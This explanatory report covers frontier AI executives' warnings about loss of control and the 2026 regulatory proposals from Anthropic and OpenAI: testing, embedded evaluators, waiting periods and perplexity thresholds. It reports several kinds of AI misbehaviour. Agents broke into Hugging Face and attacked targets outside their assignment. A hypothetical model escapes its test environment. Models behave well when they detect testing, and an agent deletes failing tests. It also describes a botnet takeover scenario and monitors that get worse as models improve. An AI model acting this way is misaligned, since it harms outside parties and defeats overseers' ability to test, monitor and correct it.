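# AI executives' warnings about autonomous systems and their dealings with governments

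## The executives, the officials and the events since 2023

Since 2023, the heads of the companies that train the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models have warned publicly that these systems could escape human control. They have taken this warning to the White House, Congress and the United Nations Security Council while continuing to build the systems. The best known of these companies, called frontier developers, are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

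The latest warnings came on 30 November 2026, four years to the day after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlined a federal law to govern how fast and how safely companies develop frontier AI. A few hours later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which they called for limits on how far AI may surpass people. Neither company proposed to stop developing AI. Amodei thinks a halt would be infeasible and undesirable, though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it believed nobody could build AI safely.

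### Four terms

An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to pursue a goal over many steps, with little human direction. An agent told to fix a faulty program opens the files, edits the code, runs the tests and tries again until they pass, whereas a chatbot answers and then waits for the user.

A model is misaligned when it pursues aims or uses means that its developers did not intend. The repair agent would be misaligned if it got the tests to pass by deleting the ones that failed. A model can be misaligned without malice or even awareness. "Alignment" is the work of closing the gap between what people want and what the model does.

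Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably correct or stop an AI system. If an engineer notices a misaligned agent and switches it off, that is a product fault rather than loss of control. Rai's *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman* reports an example from Amodei in which a group of misaligned agents takes over large parts of the internet through a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The group would run on so many computers that shutting down any one machine would achieve little.

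Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build more capable successors, which then do the same. For example, one model might write the training code for the next, which then does more of the work on its own successor. The process is "full" when no human takes part. A partial form is already under way. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, and its researchers attributed much of the gain to help from AI. The estimate covers only one company, and people still took part throughout.

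AI researchers use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human intelligence, and Altman and Brockman write about it as a future development. But on 29 September 2026, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official communications where the law allows. In US government documents from that date on, the phrase may just mean AI.

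### The executives

Amodei trained as a biologist, moved into AI in 2014 and later co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. His proposals for regulation are the most detailed in the group. He has also answered to public shareholders since 19 November 2026, eleven days before his essay, when Anthropic listed on the stock market and raised about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record.

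Altman and Brockman co-founded OpenAI, which Altman runs and where Brockman is president. Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman co-founded DeepMind. Hassabis is chief executive of what is now Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Suleyman heads Microsoft AI, the division that builds Microsoft's own models. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, usually speaks for the company on law and regulation.

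Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Elon Musk runs SpaceX, which now owns xAI, the developer of the Grok models. He founded xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter calling for a pause in the development of powerful AI.

Jensen Huang's company, Nvidia, supplies most of the chips on which frontier developers train their models, so he gains from almost any growth in AI. How much he can sell to China depends on US export rules. He was briefly out of his job in November 2026, during a scandal over his relationship with a woman whom the US government suspects of spying for China. Nvidia's board voted unanimously on 23 November to reinstate him, after deciding that he posed no risk to national security (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*).

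### The officials

President Donald Trump, who sets the policy, led the opposition to the executives' calls for more oversight in September 2026 and dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy", according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). He prefers that the companies police themselves. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment on internal controls, audits and board oversight that he and six companies signed at the end of that month.

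David Sacks, a technology investor, was Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026. He no longer makes policy decisions, but he remains one of the best-known critics of AI regulation. In early November he predicted that Democrats would try to create a federal department with the power to approve models before release. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) reports his view that such a department would lead to surveillance and censorship.

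Jay Clayton has the central coordinating role. He became Director of National Intelligence, the president's principal intelligence adviser, in August 2026, after a career in corporate law and a term as chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. In October Trump put him in charge of a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates the federal government's approach to AI but is not a regulator. It has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on the risks, the opportunities and the government's proper role. Clayton emphasizes the race, telling the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high," a remark that Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* repeats.

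Emil Michael, a former Uber executive, sits on the same task force. He is Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, responsible for keeping American military technology ahead of its rivals. The other two members listed in Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

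Scott Bessent, the Secretary of the Treasury, is not among the four, but his department houses the regulator of national banks. Banks were among the institutions that had outages in late 2026 while technicians rushed out patches for software flaws that AI had found, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*.

None of these officials can enact a federal law. Congress has so far declined to do so, and the Democrats take control of it in January 2027.

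### The events

The dealings began on 4 May 2023, when Vice President Kamala Harris and other officials met the chief executives of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, whom the White House had summoned. The same day, the White House announced $140 million for AI research and a scheme to assess AI models jointly with the companies, as Space War's *White House summons tech giants over AI dangers* (2023) reported. David Harris, a lecturer at Berkeley's business school, called it "a good start" but warned against expecting anything very meaningful from it.

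Later that month the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed it. The statement did not specify how AI might cause extinction, when it might happen or how to prevent it, which helps to explain why so many people who disagreed about much else signed it.

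Over the next two years, discussion in Washington shifted towards rivalry between states. Altman argued in a July 2024 newspaper article, summarised in Ma's *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’* (2024), that "democratic AI" had to prevail over "authoritarian AI". The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 aimed for American dominance through deregulation, faster permits, government purchasing and export controls, according to Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025). Safety became a central concern again in the summer of 2026. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that by 3 December administration officials were agreeing dates for safety controls with the companies.

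| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 4 May 2023 | The Biden White House calls in the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic | Space War |
| 30 May 2023 | Altman, Amodei and Hassabis sign the one-sentence statement on extinction risk | Center for AI Safety |
| July 2024 | Altman calls for a US-led coalition for "democratic AI" | Ma |
| January 2025 | Trump returns to office and soon rescinds Biden's 2023 order on AI oversight | ABC News |
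| 23 July 2025 | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan | Skadden |
| 12 June 2026 | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from two Anthropic models; Anthropic, unable to check citizenship, blocks all users | Freedom Bunker |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | Rai |
| September 2026 | Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier*; Altman addresses the UN Security Council | Rai |
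| 29 September 2026 | Trump and six companies sign the Accord | Mascellino |
| 4 October 2026 | Trump names Clayton to lead the Super Intelligence Force | Mint |
| 3 November 2026 | Democrats win control of Congress in the midterm elections | Freedom Bunker |
| 30 November 2026 | Amodei, then Altman and Brockman, publish their essays | Amodei; OpenAI |
| 3 December 2026 | Officials meet the Accord's six signatories and set deadlines | CNA |

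### From future models to working agents

In 2023 people discussed two sets of dangers separately. The first was present and fairly ordinary. Coverage of the May meeting focused on fraud with cloned voices, faked videos and the loss of office jobs, all of which depend on what people do with a chatbot. The second was grave and lay in the future. That same month Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the systems that worried them "will have power beyond any technology yet created". The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* records that they warned against applying similar standards to technology far below that level. On that view, the products of the day needed no special regulation.

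Agents brought the two sets together, because once a model could use software tools and work unattended for long stretches, its developers could watch it do harmful things that nobody had asked for. After the Hugging Face break-in, executives could also point to an actual event. In his September essay, Amodei described the agents involved as a highly coordinated collective that attacked targets unrelated to its assignment. He warned that a more capable group could build a botnet within six to 12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In Dublin in October, Hassabis called such incidents early warning shots. He said that current systems could not yet do the damage he feared, but that major incidents could come as early as 2027.

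The warnings still contain forecasts. The 2023 statement on extinction gave no date by which it could be proved wrong, but Amodei and Hassabis now start from incidents that outsiders can examine and make predictions for dates close enough to check.

The newer warnings also mix loss of control with misuse, where a person directs the harm. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other organisations signed an open letter warning that defenders might have only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks. A July study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, which Rai also covers, asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI. Even with practical precautions, they gave AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks a 12 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome over the next five years, which could mean more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. This estimate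 is good evidence of how worried specialists are, but much weaker evidence about whether an agent would escape its developers, because a hostile state or a criminal gang could produce the same outcome with an obedient agent.

### Four positions and where they part

Amodei wants binding law because he doubts that voluntary measures will restrain every company. Under his proposal, government agencies or licensed outside bodies would test frontier models and could block the ones that fail. His aim, which he calls "pacing", is to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting development.

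Altman and Brockman emphasize standards shared among developers, with proof of adequate safeguards required before anyone passes a set level of capability. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* says the main difference between the two essays is whether the law or an agreement among laboratories decides, and notes that OpenAI's essay gives governments no specific role. Hassabis's proposal falls somewhere between the two. He wants an international standards body to assess and certify powerful systems.

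Sceptics think the warnings are exaggerated, or convenient for the companies that issue them. Trump has called fears about AI a "hoax", and Sacks considers state approval of models the greater danger.

Others believe the warnings and conclude that the companies should stop. Abdul El-Sayed, whom Michigan elected to the Senate in November, campaigned for a pause in frontier development "at an absolute minimum" and for an agency that could order a shutdown.

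These camps disagree about facts as well as values. Where a sceptic can see the agents' behaviour as the result of badly arranged tests, an advocate of a halt sees evidence that developers have already lost control. The camps also dispute whether the companies' warnings are sincere, and the evidence for that is what the warnings cost or earn them. Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and OpenAI says that its own pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage, but a warning that costs little and attracts investors would deserve less trust. The companies' lobbying also raises the question of regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage.

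Amodei says US companies' models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. People who agree on almost everything else disagree about whether developing AI more slowly would use up that lead.

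## Anthropic's case for building AI under binding law

Amodei thinks the systems he builds could do catastrophic damage, and he asks Congress to restrain his company along with its competitors. Three of his four reasons explain why a careful company should build AI at all, and the fourth explains why such a company needs a law to support it.

### The argument for building

In his November essay, Amodei argues that the size of the risk from AI depends on the people who build it and the societies that govern it. He rejects the view, held by some, that the chance of disaster is fixed. A developer's safeguards determine whether a terrorist can use its model to make a biological weapon. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can see inside it, and whether anyone will hold it back when something looks wrong. He says good choices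 can make the risk very small, though they cannot remove it.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who covers AI safety in the newsletter thezvi, objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's models. But he says Amodei does not explain why Anthropic could build far stronger ones safely, or how it would notice in time if it could not. This gap is serious because Amodei has promised to stop if safe development proves impossible, and Anthropic can keep that promise only if it recognises when that happens.

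Amodei argues that abstaining from building AI would leave the field to others, including authoritarian governments, and deprive people of the benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

Mowshowitz thinks this conflates two objections to a pause. He wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it, as the writer Scott Alexander had also asked. If so, the only obstacle is the lack of an agreement, and diplomacy becomes urgent. If not, Amodei thinks the benefits justify the danger even with no rival to fear. Amodei has partly answered the question. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* describes his September plan for four levels of agreement with other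 countries, which starts with a ban on uses such as bioweapons and ends with limits on the overall pace of development. He would apparently accept slower AI development under a treaty if other countries' compliance could be checked.

Amodei also thinks that a careful company changes how its rivals behave, an effect he calls the "race to the top". Anthropic publishes safety methods that rivals can copy and risk analyses that help the public judge the whole industry. Competition for staff adds to the pressure on rivals. When a recruit picks Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such messages, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

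At least one case fits. Anthropic promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI then made the same promise. The recruitment story is weaker evidence because it comes from the head of the company it flatters. Mowshowitz also points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever Anthropic is proud of, which could mislead its rivals about what attracts people.

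Amodei acknowledges that a leading company has more influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has spent six years trying to manage this tension, has made many mistakes, and has a record that supports the strategy. In a footnote he adds that the race to the top still works for a company that is not in the lead, though less powerfully.

Mowshowitz uses that footnote against him, arguing that a company that can set an example from second place doesn't need to lead. He also considers Anthropic's "top" woefully inadequate, so that the extra safety doesn't make up for the extra speed. This trade is hard to evaluate because nobody can observe how fast AI would have advanced without Anthropic. But the harm from the extra speed has probably grown. By Amodei's account, AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps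 to build its successors.

His last reason concerns companies that don't care what recruits think of them. He writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies, including his own, as a complete solution. Because laws take time to pass, he wants the companies to agree on voluntary standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

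### From limited rules to a speed limit

In January 2026, Amodei asked for much less. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) warned against "doomerism", meaning a quasi-religious way of treating AI risk, and urged governments to intervene as surgically as possible. Amodei wrote that regulation can destroy economic value and coerce people who doubt the risks and may turn out to be right. He wanted limited rules while people found out whether stronger ones were justified, which would require stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger and enough detail about it to write rules that would help. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, took the message to be that AI might kill everyone but that people should not call for anything too burdensome.

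By June, Amodei thought there was enough evidence to justify binding rules. Anthropic had built Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company withheld it from the public. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explained that he had not asked for binding rules sooner because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, so legislators might have required the wrong precautions. Anthropic's own voluntary rules had this problem. Requirements that hardly mattered could take up 95 per cent of the compliance work, he wrote, while some of the largest risks were not covered. The company had therefore supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents.

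He now wanted regulators to treat AI models more like aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies an airliner before it carries passengers and can ground one that proves unsafe. Under his proposal, a government agency or an authorised private tester would examine every model above a set amount of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

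The comparison with aircraft is weak on the timing of inspections. Inspectors can wait until an airliner is nearly ready to fly because it endangers few people outside the factory while it is being built. But an AI model can harm outsiders while its developer is still testing it, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in July, so a check at release comes too late to prevent such harm.

In September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down: that break-in and the growing use of AI to build AI. He proposed three steps: evaluators inside every frontier developer, common standards and limits among companies in democracies, and an attempt at agreement with authoritarian states. Companies might need antitrust exemptions for the second step, since competitors who agree to slow down can look like a cartel.

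Amodei had opposed a pause in 2023 because he saw no use for the extra time. The models of that period could not deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study. Amodei thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on safety. According to NDTV Profit, the work he had in mind includes fixing weak monitoring and test environments, and learning to read what happens inside a model.

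The November essay outlines a law based on these ideas. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, believes this is the first time the head of a frontier developer has asked for a legal limit on the speed of self-improvement. Amodei has promised to make passing as much of the outline as possible one of his top priorities.

### Risk assessment

To see how the five principles would fit together, suppose that Congress enacts them in 2027 and a company plans to start training a model called Heron on 1 March 2028.

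The company would first have to assess Heron's risks, then assess them again before its own staff used the model. The rules Anthropic supported earlier applied to models on sale. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to him that summarizes the plan in full, adds that companies would have to disclose serious incidents publicly but could reserve sensitive material for regulators or independent evaluators. Under the plan, the company files its first assessment on 15 February. In April a half-trained version of Heron breaks out of its test environment, and the company tells the public. It files the second assessment at the start of July, shortly before its engineers begin to use the finished model.

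The February document is a forecast, because Heron does not exist yet. It has to extrapolate from earlier models, and it was written by employees of a company that wants to proceed. To address this, Amodei proposes having outsiders audit the assessments. Mowshowitz strongly supports this but asks who would do the auditing and who would decide what an assessment must contain. He doubts that anyone can specify a report that xAI or Meta could not game if they chose to.

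Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic could game one too. The company wrote a framework to comply with California's transparency law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as its own safety rules. He takes this as proof that Anthropic will prepare one submission for the law and a different one "for real". A legal filing and an internal policy have different readers, so having both is not evidence of deceit. It does suggest that an auditor who sees only the filing could miss how the company makes its decisions.

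### Testing and auditing

The second principle keeps the aviation model but moves the checks earlier. Government agencies, or private organisations they license, would test frontier models for dangers in biology and cybersecurity, loss of control and other risks to national security. They would also attack the company's defences to see whether a thief could steal the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. If the risk was unacceptable, the government could block the company from selling the model, using it internally or even training it.

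Heron finishes training on 3 July 2028, and the testers start work. On 20 August they report that Heron gives usable help with a dangerous pathogen. The government blocks the release. The company could contest this through a set administrative process but repairs the safeguards instead, and Heron passes on 25 September.

All this depends on tests that work. The major companies already test their models before release, and Mowshowitz says it would be insane not to, but he sees no guarantee that mandatory tests would constrain the companies. Amodei himself warned in September that powerful models may evade assessments, for example by behaving well when they detect one. A private tester chosen and paid by the company also has a reason to be lenient. A government could reduce that risk by assigning the testers itself.

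Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, says that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his view that the regulator would become the single point of failure. Amodei did ask in June for safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and the administrative process in the November plan serves the same purpose. But such safeguards restrain officials only if courts enforce them quickly, because a developer could lose its whole lead during a delay of a few months.

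There is also a dispute over which companies the law would cover. Amodei says the regulation he supports falls entirely or disproportionately on frontier companies. A critic quoted by Hot Air says that sample legislation from Anthropic's lobbyists would cover any model whose training took at least 10^25 arithmetic operations. The critic puts today's leading models at about 10^27, a hundred times as many, while California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26. If those figures are right, the draft would cover far more than the leading companies. A low threshold makes some sense because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from less computing, but it would also burden the developers of many smaller models that pose none of the dangers Amodei describes.

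### Embedded evaluators

Amodei would require every frontier developer to have embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company, as supervisors do in large banks, with access close to an employee's. They could come from the government or from private organisations it licenses. In the September version, evaluators could enter the offices, use internal systems and read risk assessments. They could publish their findings independently, with limited restrictions for confidentiality and security.

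The other principles rely heavily on these evaluators. A regulator can read in Heron's February assessment what the company says it will do, but an evaluator who has sat with the engineers since March can check whether they do it, "at the level of nuts and bolts", as Amodei puts it. In April, an evaluator makes sure that Heron's escape from its test environment is made public and not just recorded in an internal log.

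A company could defeat the arrangement without breaking any rule, by granting access slowly or classing important documents as trade secrets. Mowshowitz says something like this has already happened to the voluntary version. He calls the commitments by Anthropic and OpenAI excellent, but reports that neither gives evaluators an employee's full access, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect. Anthropic, for example, redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative in its November review. Legislators could address this by making evaluators personally liable for leaks and removing the company's right to refuse them, which is closer to how bank supervision works.

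### The waiting period

Amodei treats recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At the mild end, engineers have used AI for years to speed up calculations on their chips or to write code that filters data. Full self-improvement is at the far end, and he considers it dangerous for any company to attempt. He wants a rule that stops companies before they reach that point.

Amodei's rule would make companies wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a new frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models. An agency could later lengthen the wait substantially, and there would probably be narrow exceptions for safety and security work. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Engineers would keep using the older model while they studied the new one, so each new model's boost to research would arrive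 later.

Heron finished training on 3 July, so a 60-day wait would last until 1 September and a 90-day wait until 1 October. During the wait, Heron could help repair the company's security but could not design its successor's training.

The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculated how much time Anthropic's self-imposed 14-day wait would gain. He assumed that six more generations of Claude would separate the take-off of self-improvement from the point at which Anthropic could no longer stop it, and that all progress would stop during each wait, for a total gain of 84 days. On the same assumptions, the legal wait would gain between 360 and 540 days, roughly the lower half of the "year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September.

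Those assumptions are generous. Research would continue during the wait, with the older model's help, and Häggström suspects that six generations may be a gross overestimate. With three generations, even the 90-day wait would gain at most 270 days. Andrew Yoon, head of research at the nonprofit CivAI, also thinks the proposed waits are too short and would let the industry get dangerously close to full self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). An agency could extend the wait, but only if it recognised the danger early enough.

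A company in a hurry could get around the rule in several ways. It could advance in small steps and claim that no single model was "significantly" more capable than the last. It could start using Heron in June, before training formally ended. The exception for safety work may be the biggest loophole, because research that makes a model safer often makes it more capable too. A model that follows instructions more faithfully, for example, is both safer and a better research assistant. Amodei said in September that limits on the use of AI to improve AI might be easier to circumvent than assessments of a model's behaviour. His embedded evaluators are the obvious remedy. An evaluator reading Heron's usage logs on 10 August could discover that a team had asked it to write training code for the next model.

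Häggström objects mainly on moral grounds. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do, so Amodei should adopt the longer wait now. But leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that waited 90 days alone could fall behind and lose the influence that the race to the top requires. A law would impose the same wait on every American rival. This argument answers Häggström only if one accepts that Anthropic's place at the front makes everyone safer.

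The wait also fits the standard Amodei set in January less well than the other principles do. He says AI cannot yet carry out full self-improvement, so he is asking Congress to act on a forecast. The forecast does have data behind it. Freedom Bunker reports that METR estimated that perhaps 80 per cent of the recent speed-up at Anthropic came from AI doing AI research.

### Capability growth tied to safety

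Under the testing principle, the government blocks a model because it has found an unacceptable risk. Amodei's fifth principle goes further by having an agency set capability thresholds and specify the safety and security measures a company must have in place before it trains or deploys a model above each one. A company without those measures would have to wait, even if nobody could point to an imminent danger. Amodei suggests giving this role to the AI safety body inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

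Suppose the agency requires companies to keep the weights of any model that can break into well-defended networks by itself safe from theft by foreign intelligence services. Heron passes its tests on 25 September, and its waiting period ends on 1 October. But Heron can break into such networks and the company's security is too weak, so the agency blocks the release until 20 November, when the company has rebuilt its computing cluster. If the agency had foreseen Heron's ability in February, it could have stopped the training from starting.

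Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power. A cap is simpler to write, but it slows safe and unsafe developers equally, and a company can partly escape it with more efficient training methods. Thresholds reward a company for solving its safety problems by letting it move on once it has solved them. But they also give it a reason to make a model look weaker than it is. A developer could test Heron without the tools it needs to perform at its best, or lobby for a threshold just above its next model.

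Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, doubt that the approach can work at all. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators know how to reliably determine what dangers a model will pose, so companies could continue dangerous work "with a stamp of approval" (quoted in Common Dreams). Their objection is strongest for loss of control. Testers can measure whether Heron can break into a network, but they cannot measure as directly whether it will obey people in untested circumstances. An agency could refuse permission whenever the evidence was unclear, but in practice that might amount to the halt that Amodei rejects.

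The fifth principle is also the hardest to reconcile with Anthropic's lobbying. Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the legal research group LawAI, agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but says an industry draft Anthropic promoted in October would have restricted the government's power to block models, except where they posed imminent catastrophic harm.

### Liability and state law

Amodei does not want the five principles to replace the ordinary law of negligence, under which people who cause harm through carelessness must pay for it. A company that followed every rule could still lose in court. If Heron went on sale on 20 November with all its approvals and then shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital could sue, and the court would ask whether the company had taken reasonable care. Responsibility would depend on fault, so a hospital that had ignored security warnings might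 bear part of the loss.

He also disagrees with people who think liability alone would keep AI safe. Mowshowitz agrees with him on both points because the incentives are misaligned. Liability fails in the worst cases because a company can't pay damages larger than its own value, and a court can't compensate anyone after a catastrophe that destroys the courts. For smaller harms, the threat of a lawsuit may be more effective than an inspector, since it gives the company a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has listed.

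Amodei wants Congress to set a minimum standard that states may exceed in most areas. He opposes broad preemption, in which a federal rule stops states from making their own. Mowshowitz would let federal rules override state laws on matters such as deepfakes and content labels, but not on frontier safety, where he would accept at most a very narrow exception. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a similar minimum on 19 November for the FRONTIER Act, a bill on transparency, audits and incident reports. The bill would override weaker state laws but keep more protective ones in force.

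Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide which laws are more protective. The comparison will not always be obvious, because a state that required a 120-day wait but not embedded evaluators would be stricter than Amodei's plan in one respect and weaker in another.

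## What OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta propose

Amodei's five principles deal with models that misbehave and people who misuse them. In OpenAI's essay of 30 November, Altman and Brockman add a danger that could remain after developers had solved both problems. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it was far enough beyond their understanding.

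### Aligned but out of control

Suppose a government uses an AI system to plan its electricity grid, and the system's aims match the public's exactly. At first the engineers can follow its plans, and they correct one that leaves a hospital without a backup supply. Several generations later, each plan contains millions of connected decisions, and no engineer can explain any of them. The engineers still have the authority to reject a plan, but they can no longer correct the system because they can't tell a good plan from a bad one. Rejecting plans also becomes more disruptive as more of the country depends on them.

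The argument is more convincing as a point about verification than as a claim that good AI would take over. A perfectly aligned system might explain itself and stop when told to, which would leave people in charge. But engineers would need some way to know that the alignment was perfect, and they can't check a system they don't understand.

Altman and Brockman derive their first principle from this argument, a limit on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limit could rise as confidence in safety, security and alignment techniques grows, and as people become more capable. The first condition doesn't fit the argument well. If an aligned system can still be out of control, better alignment alone doesn't justify raising the limit, but better tools for understanding the system would. The second condition fits well, since engineers with good software for checking plans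 could safely use a more capable planner.

In a post on X that NDTV Profit (2026) reproduces, Altman wrote that alignment and people's ability to monitor models will limit progress in the near term, and that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming. He admitted that this position does not come naturally to him because he loves technological acceleration.

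The second principle, proof of safeguards before each capability threshold, resembles Amodei's fifth, but Altman and Brockman say more about the first threshold. They would make it depend on monitorability, which is how well people can follow what a model is doing and why.

Developers now rely heavily on chain-of-thought monitoring. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and a monitor, often another AI model, checks those steps for problems. If a model writes that it will delete a failing test, the monitor can alert an engineer. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects the main methods of checking alignment to get worse as models improve, partly because models increasingly detect when someone is testing or training them. He suggests requiring developers to invent a successor to these monitors before they cross the first limit.

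Altman and Brockman want all developers to share these standards because a company that slows down alone can't tell whether its rivals are taking similar care. They cite OpenAI's pause in September as an example.

### How perplexity works

Altman and Brockman favour measuring a threshold by perplexity, alongside other evaluations, and call perplexity their closest approximation of a model's IQ. Pachocki had argued for this measure in detail eight days earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

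A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. To measure perplexity, a tester runs the model on text it has not seen before and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The tester takes the negative logarithm of each probability, averages the results and takes the exponential of that average. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N:

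perplexity = exp[−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N]

If a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, their negative logarithms are about 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 1.39. These average 1.04, and the exponential of 1.04 is about 2.83. The model's average uncertainty is therefore the same as in a choice among 2.83 equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would score 1.

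OpenAI publishes log-perplexity, the average from which perplexity is calculated. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains that the test text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company keeps out of training. The perplexities below assume natural logarithms, which are standard.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities Pachocki associates with it |
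|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent OpenAI model | 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics |
| Next range | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

The typical probability given to the correct token (the geometric mean) rises from about 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 to about 47 per cent for the mathematics model. Even small further gains are hard, because a model that already knows the grammar of a program can improve its predictions only by working out what the program does. Pachocki thinks most new abilities come from this kind of progress in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. Later stages mainly draw those abilities out.

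He also expects AI to speed up pretraining research. After OpenAI's models began to solve problems that mathematicians had considered for years, he concluded that AI research could conceivably see a similar rush of discoveries as soon as 2027. Each discovery could produce a better predictor, which would be better at finding the next discovery. He doubts that work on alignment and monitoring could keep up.

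A limit on perplexity would have one clear advantage over a limit on computing power. Tenobrus, who works at METR and was writing in a personal capacity, notes that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently, which a cap on the amount would miss. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes him and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. Yudkowsky points out that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. A developer approaching 0.70 would know that something new was probably coming, but not whether it would be a better proof technique or a better way to break into networks. That uncertainty is a reason to pause and examine the model, but it also makes any particular limit hard to defend.

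### Where perplexity falls short

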